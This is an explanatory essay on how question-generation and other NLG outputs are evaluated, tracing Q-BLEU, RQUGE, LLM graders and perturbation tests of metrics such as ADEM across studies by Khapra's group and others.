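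*Evaluation of Question Generation Needs More References* (Oh, Go and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the single reference matters, using 3,164 human judgements of whether generated questions were acceptable for a quiz. ChatGPT wrote 20 paraphrases of each reference question, and the generated question received its highest score against any of them. The Pearson correlation with people's judgements rose from 0.203 to 0.363 for BLEU-4, from 0.291 to 0.380 for ROUGE-L, and from 0.474 to 0.502 for BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings. About five paraphrases gave most of the gain.

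So much of BLEU's trouble comes from having only one reference. The same is probably true of Q-BLEU, though Oh and colleagues did not test Q-BLEU. Their method would work with it unchanged. It would help a paraphrase such as "Who directed Titanic?", but not the Leinster question, which is a different question from its reference.

### The meaning of answerability changed

Later raters were also judging something different from the 2018 annotators, who could not see the source and rated whether the question contained enough information. A year later, Nema and colleagues themselves wanted questions to be answerable from the passage and specific to the given answer. Mohammadshahi and colleagues kept part of the older meaning by having raters check for a question word and the necessary names, but their raters also checked that the question fitted the intended answer. QGEval requires the passage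 to provide a distinct answer.

An example from QGEval shows how much these meanings can differ. The passage mentions a Taoist text, one of the first printed works the Mongols sponsored, that was inscribed with the name of Töregene Khatun, Ögedei's wife. One model generated a question asking which Mongol ruler's name was on such a work. The question got full marks for fluency and clarity, and someone who couldn't see the passage would have no reason to mark it down for missing information. The QGEval raters gave it 1.33 out of 3 for answerability because it wrongly describes her as the ruler.

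Q-BLEU can detect this kind of error only by luck, because its calculation doesn't use the passage. The later tests are therefore partly unfair to it as a measure of what Nema and Khapra meant by answerability, but they are a fair test of it as a metric for reading-comprehension questions, since people who generate those need the stricter property.

### Answering the question

RQUGE measures the stricter property more directly. It scores a question in two steps:

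1. A question-answering model, UnifiedQAv2, reads the passage and the generated question and produces an answer.
2. A second model compares this answer with the intended one, taking the question and passage into account, and gives a score from 1 to 5. Its training data included human ratings of answers to reading-comprehension questions.

If the question is clear and asks for the right thing, the two answers should match, whatever words the question uses. In one of the paper's examples, the reference question is "Where are some of the best medical facilities in East-Central Europe located?" and the answer is Warsaw. A question about the location of a children's hospital in the city scores 0.07 on BLEU but gets full marks on RQUGE. Changing "East-Central" to "West-Central" in the reference question produces a question that scores 0.80 on BLEU and zero on RQUGE.

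QAScore uses a related idea without producing an answer. It hides the words of the correct answer one at a time and measures how well a language model guesses each one from the passage, the question and the rest of the answer. A good question should make the hidden words easier to guess.

Mohammadshahi and colleagues also tested RQUGE in training, as Nema and Khapra had done with Q-BLEU. They had a generator write several questions for each answer, kept the one that RQUGE scored highest, and trained a question-answering model on the selected questions. On MS MARCO, this model's F1 score was on average 18.3 percent higher than those of models trained on questions chosen by other methods. Q-BLEU was not one of those methods, and it could not be used in a real application of this kind because there would be no reference question to compare with.

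RQUGE can overrate a bad question because its question-answering model can infer the intended meaning, much as the annotators in Nema and Khapra's early trials used the source to repair damaged questions. RQUGE gave 4.81 out of 5 to "cost of wooden shutters", which isn't a proper question. It still gave 4.65 to another question after "the Kuznets curve" was replaced with "the Piketty curve". Its highest correlations also come from its inventors' tests on SQuAD and Natural Questions, and UnifiedQAv2 had been trained on both. On Oh and colleagues' quiz data, its correlation was 0.293, well below BLEURT's 0.474.

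### Grading by a large language model

The other main successor is the LLM evaluator, a large language model that grades the question. The researcher gives it the passage, the intended answer, the generated question, a definition of the quality to be judged and a scoring scale, and usually tells it to reason before scoring the question. Unlike Q-BLEU, the same evaluator can apply any written definition of answerability.

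Fu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 450 of the QGEval questions. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.296 with people's answerability ratings when it was asked directly, and 0.356 with G-Eval, a method that has it reason in steps. RQUGE's correlation on the same questions was 0.250.

In a 2026 study, Fu and colleagues found that evaluators do better if a small model first checks the question for specific errors. They defined ten types of error, such as a vague question, a factual mistake or a mismatch with the intended answer, plus a label for no error. The small model reads the passage, answer and question and predicts which labels apply. The evaluator then receives the errors relevant to the quality it is grading, with descriptions, and scores the question.

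The best combination used Claude 3.5 Haiku and had a correlation of 0.460 with the answerability ratings on all of QGEval, up from 0.398 without the list of errors. On SimQG its correlation was 0.707, compared with 0.220 for Q-BLEU. The other evaluators were GPT-4o and two open models with about eight billion parameters each. All four are well behind the best models of late 2026, so LLM evaluators can probably do better now than these figures suggest.

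When the evaluators made mistakes, they usually scored questions too high. Without the list of errors, the open model LLaMA-3 gave full marks for answerability to 83.7 percent of the questions that people had rated 2 or lower out of 3. With the list, it still gave full marks to 71.7 percent of them.

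## How does Q-BLEU fit Khapra's wider work on evaluation?

Khapra's group has also studied how often LLM evaluators miss errors, using a method much like that of the 2018 study of damaged questions. The researchers take a good text, damage it in a known way, check whether a metric's score falls, and compare the result with how people judge the damage. Between 2019 and 2024, Khapra and co-authors applied versions of this method to chatbot replies, summaries, translations and long answers from language models. Ananya Sai, then a doctoral student at IIT Madras, is first author of four of the papers, and Nema is not an author of any.

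The link between Q-BLEU and Khapra's 2021 and 2024 tests of metrics is an inference from how the studies work. Khapra and the co-authors do not present these papers as one programme that began with Q-BLEU. They cite the 2018 Q-BLEU study for its findings about questions, but their later tests draw on CheckList, a method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020 for testing language models with many small, targeted examples.

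### Scrambled chatbot replies

Lowe and colleagues trained ADEM to score chatbot replies from 1 to 5, and its scores agreed with people's ratings much better than BLEU's did. In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested how easily it could be fooled. They took Twitter conversations whose replies people had rated at least 4 out of 5 on average, altered the replies, and compared ADEM's scores before and after. For some of the alterations, people also rated 150 examples.

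| Reply | ADEM's average | People's average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.75 | at least 4 |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 4.83 |
| 25 common function words removed | 2.80 | 4.6 |
| All function words on a standard list removed | 2.69 | 4.2 |
| Only nouns, pronouns and verbs kept | 2.80 | 2.78 |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | not rated |
| Replaced with "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | not rated |

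People's ratings drop by two points between the mildest alteration and the most severe one they rated, while ADEM's average hardly changes. That narrow range isn't necessarily a fault, because correlation ignores the scale of the scores and the original replies were all good. The reversed replies are stronger evidence against ADEM, which scored them above the originals 49 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. It scored the stock reply above the original 87 percent of the time, so a chatbot that gave only that reply would usually outscore the people who wrote the originals.

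ADEM turns the conversation, the reference reply and the reply being scored into vectors (lists of numbers), here called c, r and x, and computes:

score = (cᵀMx + rᵀNx − α) / β

Training sets the matrices M and N, and the constants α and β put the initial predictions between 1 and 5. Sai and colleagues blame this formula for the clustering. For a given conversation and reference, the score is a linear function of x, and ADEM's vectors for 200,000 replies pointed in similar directions (their average cosine similarity to the mean was about 0.6, where 1 means identical directions). But linearity can't be the whole explanation, because larger numbers in M and N would spread the same replies further apart. Lowe and colleagues had already noticed that ADEM was too conservative, and suggested the simpler explanation that their training method penalised large errors heavily, which made predictions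 close to the average the safest.

In the 2019 study, Sai and colleagues also deliberately attacked ADEM by searching 470,000 Twitter replies for the ones it would score highest in a given conversation. ADEM's scores for the replies they found averaged 3.93. On 250 examples, annotators gave the replies ADEM scored highest an average of 1.9. In a conversation with someone getting over a cold, ADEM gave 3.9 to an offer of something autographed, which humans rated 1, and 2.9 to a reply hoping the cold would clear up soon, which humans rated 5.

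### From one score to several criteria

By 2020 there were many more metrics to test. Sai, Akash Kumar Mohankumar and Khapra counted at least 36 new ones since 2015, compared with about ten in use before that, in *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems*, which later appeared in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys*. (Sai and Khapra also gave a tutorial on the subject in 2021.)

Their taxonomy first separates metrics that use the context (the passage, image or conversation the text responds to) from those that only compare the text with a reference. It then separates trained metrics from untrained ones, and finally sorts them by the information they use. BLEU is context-free, untrained and based on words. ADEM is context-dependent and trained. Q-BLEU is context-free and trained, and belongs with the metrics that combine precomputed features such as precision and recall. The survey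 lists only the Q-metrics as designed for question generation, and it lists no context-dependent metric for that task.

The survey collects five criticisms of automatic metrics from earlier studies:

- They often correlate poorly with people's ratings.
- A single score doesn't show what is wrong with a text.
- Some have biases, such as BLEU's preference for translation systems built on n-grams over rule-based ones.
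- Researchers use them for tasks they do not suit.
- Even metrics designed for a task miss important details, such as factual errors in summaries.

Q-BLEU was an answer to the fourth of these, since BLEU was designed for translation. The others still apply to it to some degree. The survey recommends more metrics that are specific to a task and use the context. Q-BLEU is specific to question generation but doesn't use the context. The survey also asks for separate scores for separate qualities. Its example is a question generator that scores low on fluency and high on answerability, which some people might prefer because "who director of Titanic" still conveys the question. Q-BLEU's last step hides this difference by mixing the answerability score with BLEU, though users could easily report the two separately.

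In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) tested how well metrics capture separate qualities of a text, such as fluency and relevance. They covered six tasks, 25 metrics and 18 criteria. In existing sets of human ratings, including the one from Nema and Khapra's study, a text's scores on different criteria were often only weakly correlated. The metrics also matched the human ratings poorly. Of 271 correlations between a metric and a criterion, 228 were below 0.3 and only two were above 0.5.

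They then wrote 34 templates that each damage a text in one respect, plus some harmless changes such as turning "2 hours" into "two hours". Fifteen computer science graduates rated how much each kind of change alters a sentence, from 0 to 10. With all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the test measures:

deviation = (change in people's score) − (change in the metric's score)

If people take off 0.8 and the metric takes off 0.1, the deviation is -0.7. Zero means that the two agree.

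For question generation, the templates included dropping the question word and changing the nouns. Nema and Khapra had used similar kinds of damage to design their metric, so Q-BLEU was meant to detect such changes. But Sai and colleagues, from Khapra's own group, found that Q-BLEU4 and Q-ROUGE were among the metrics whose scores hardly changed in response.

The published Q-BLEU1 weights for SQuAD help to explain this. One template turns "When was he born?" into "Was he born?", which is a different question. I calculate that the altered question would still score about 0.68 out of 1, if the program ignores the class of names, which is empty in both questions. Another template turns "Why did Mary go to the school?" into "Why did Raj go to the market?", which would score 0.51 even though the person and place have both changed.

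The 2021 test is cruder than the 2018 one in that it uses a single average penalty for each kind of change, while Nema and Khapra had people rate each damaged question. A single penalty can't allow for cases like the Tesla question, where one name matters far more than the others.

No metric did well on everything. BLEURT's scores fell when the words were jumbled and BERTScore's did not, but BERTScore handled correct alternatives to the reference better. Sai and colleagues suggested combining metrics with different strengths, and argued that a good correlation with overall quality is not enough to justify a new metric.

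### Indian languages

In the next study, *IndicMT Eval*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2022) judged metrics on real output. They collected 7,000 translations by having seven systems translate 200 English sentences into Tamil, Gujarati, Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam. One system's Gujarati output was unintelligible, so they replaced it with the human reference translations. Annotators marked up to five errors in each translation, and its score was 25 minus penalties for the type and severity of each error.

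Good ratings were harder to get than in 2018. Sai and colleagues first tried crowd workers and had them discuss their disagreements, as Nema and Khapra had done. This time discussion did not produce consistent ratings, so the researchers hired language experts experienced in translation. They also found that annotators overlooked some errors when they could see a reference translation. Nema and Khapra had hidden the source because of a similar bias.

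These are the average Pearson correlations with the experts' scores across the five languages:

| Metric | What it uses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | Single words | 0.314 |
| BLEU-4 | Runs of up to four words | 0.184 |
| chrF++ | Runs of characters, and single words and pairs | 0.348 |
| BERTScore with MuRIL | Word meanings, from a model trained on Indian languages | 0.394 |
| BLEURT-20 | A neural network trained on human ratings | 0.440 |
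| COMET-MQM | A similar network that also reads the source sentence | 0.557 |

The correlation falls as BLEU counts longer runs of words, as it did for damaged questions on SQuAD and WikiMovies. The cause is probably different here. Indian languages allow a freer word order than European ones and express more grammar through word endings, so two good translations can share few exact runs of words. Training on human ratings helped, but not every trained metric did well. PRISM, whose training data included only one Indian language (Bengali, which was not in the test), averaged 0.094, worse than BLEU.

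Most metrics agreed with the experts better on errors of meaning than on errors of fluency. Sai and colleagues then trained COMET further on their own annotations to produce Indic-COMET. On sentences held back from training, Indic-COMET had an average correlation of 0.537, compared with 0.497 for COMET-MQM. It also did somewhat better on another group's set of deliberately difficult translations, scoring 0.306 compared with 0.272 on a measure of rank agreement. By this point, the main evidence for the metric came from real translations, and altered text was a secondary check.

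Khapra's group returned to question generation with *IndicNLG Benchmark* (Kumar, Shrotriya and colleagues, 2022), which covers 11 Indian languages. They used a translation program to convert SQuAD into each language because writing new questions would have been expensive. This gave them 98,027 examples per language, each with a sentence, an answer and a question. People checked samples from three of the benchmark's other datasets, but the annotation budget did not cover the questions, so the group relied on earlier work that had found the program's translations to be good.

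This suggests that the group didn't apply the lessons of 2018 to everything that followed. Any metric that compares a generated question with a reference here is affected by the translation program's mistakes, and there are no human ratings of answerability for fitting Q-BLEU's weights. Q-BLEU would also need rebuilding before anyone could use it on these questions. The 2018 program finds names by their capital letters, which the scripts of these languages don't have. It also needs a list of function words for each language, and languages such as Tamil and Malayalam use word endings to express much of what English expresses with function words.

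### Language models as graders

The group again relied mainly on damaged text when it tested LLM evaluators. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) took GPT-4 Turbo's answers to 500 prompts and had the same model insert 22 kinds of error, including misspellings, wrong names, faulty sums and ignored instructions. Students checked each altered answer and kept it as an error only if it deserved a lower mark. The final set had 1,884 answers with errors and 516 with harmless changes, such as paraphrases.

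They tested five evaluators, which on average missed more than half of the errors. The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the five when it had no reference answer. The middle columns give the percentage of errors it missed.

| How it graded | Long-form writing | Facts | Following instructions | Reasoning | Harmless changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, with an explanation | 57 | 54 | 57 | 25 | 71 |
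| One answer, with a marking guide | 85 | 73 | 80 | 33 | 96 |
| Two answers side by side, with detailed rules | 64 | 42 | 61 | 32 | 72 |
| One answer, compared with a reference | 26 | 11 | 49 | 4 | 63 |

The marking guide seems to make things worse, but it came with a scale of only 1 to 3, which leaves little room to penalise a spelling mistake. A scale of 1 to 5 helped slightly. In some cases the evaluator mentioned the error in its explanation but left the score unchanged.

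The figures in the last row look much better partly because the test is easier to pass. Without a reference, an evaluator misses an error if it gives the damaged answer the same score as the original. With a reference, it misses an error only if it gives the damaged answer full marks, so a harsh evaluator will appear to catch nearly every error. Llama-3-70B missed at most 5 percent of the errors in any category with a reference, but it gave full marks to only 13 percent of the answers with harmless changes.

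A second study gives better evidence that references help. In *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs* (2024), Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues trained a small evaluator called Hercule, based on a Llama model with eight billion parameters. Hercule reads a question and a reply in one of six languages, such as Bengali or Urdu, together with a reference answer and marking guide in English, and produces an explanation and a score from 1 to 5. To test it, the researchers used answers that GPT-4o had written to deserve particular scores and that they had checked themselves. Hercule's agreement with those scores, measured by a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.73, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o, which wasn't specially trained for the task. For a version of Hercule trained without reference answers, the figure was only about 0.66.

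Native speakers rated real replies from three models in four languages. Hercule's scores correlated better with these ratings than GPT-4o's did in Bengali, Telugu and Urdu, but worse in Hindi. When Hercule made larger mistakes, its scores tended to be too high. On some reasoning questions, it generated its own answer and ignored the reference. Much stronger models have replaced all the evaluators in both studies since 2024, so the error rates are out of date, but anyone could repeat the tests on newer models.

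Six years after Q-BLEU, Khapra's papers therefore still favour references where they are available, but use them differently. A language model can check a reply's content against a reference answer even when the two are worded quite differently. Counting matching words, as Q-BLEU does with its reference question, cannot do this. In the study of blind spots, Khapra and his co-authors acknowledge that many open-ended questions have no suitable reference.

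The two 2024 papers differ in emphasis on whether to use LLM evaluators at all. The study of blind spots calls them unreliable and advises caution. The paper on Hercule, published four months later, accepts that they have limitations but calls them the preferred approach, because nothing else is as cheap or works at the same scale. Khapra wrote both papers with several co-authors, so they may not express exactly what he would say alone.
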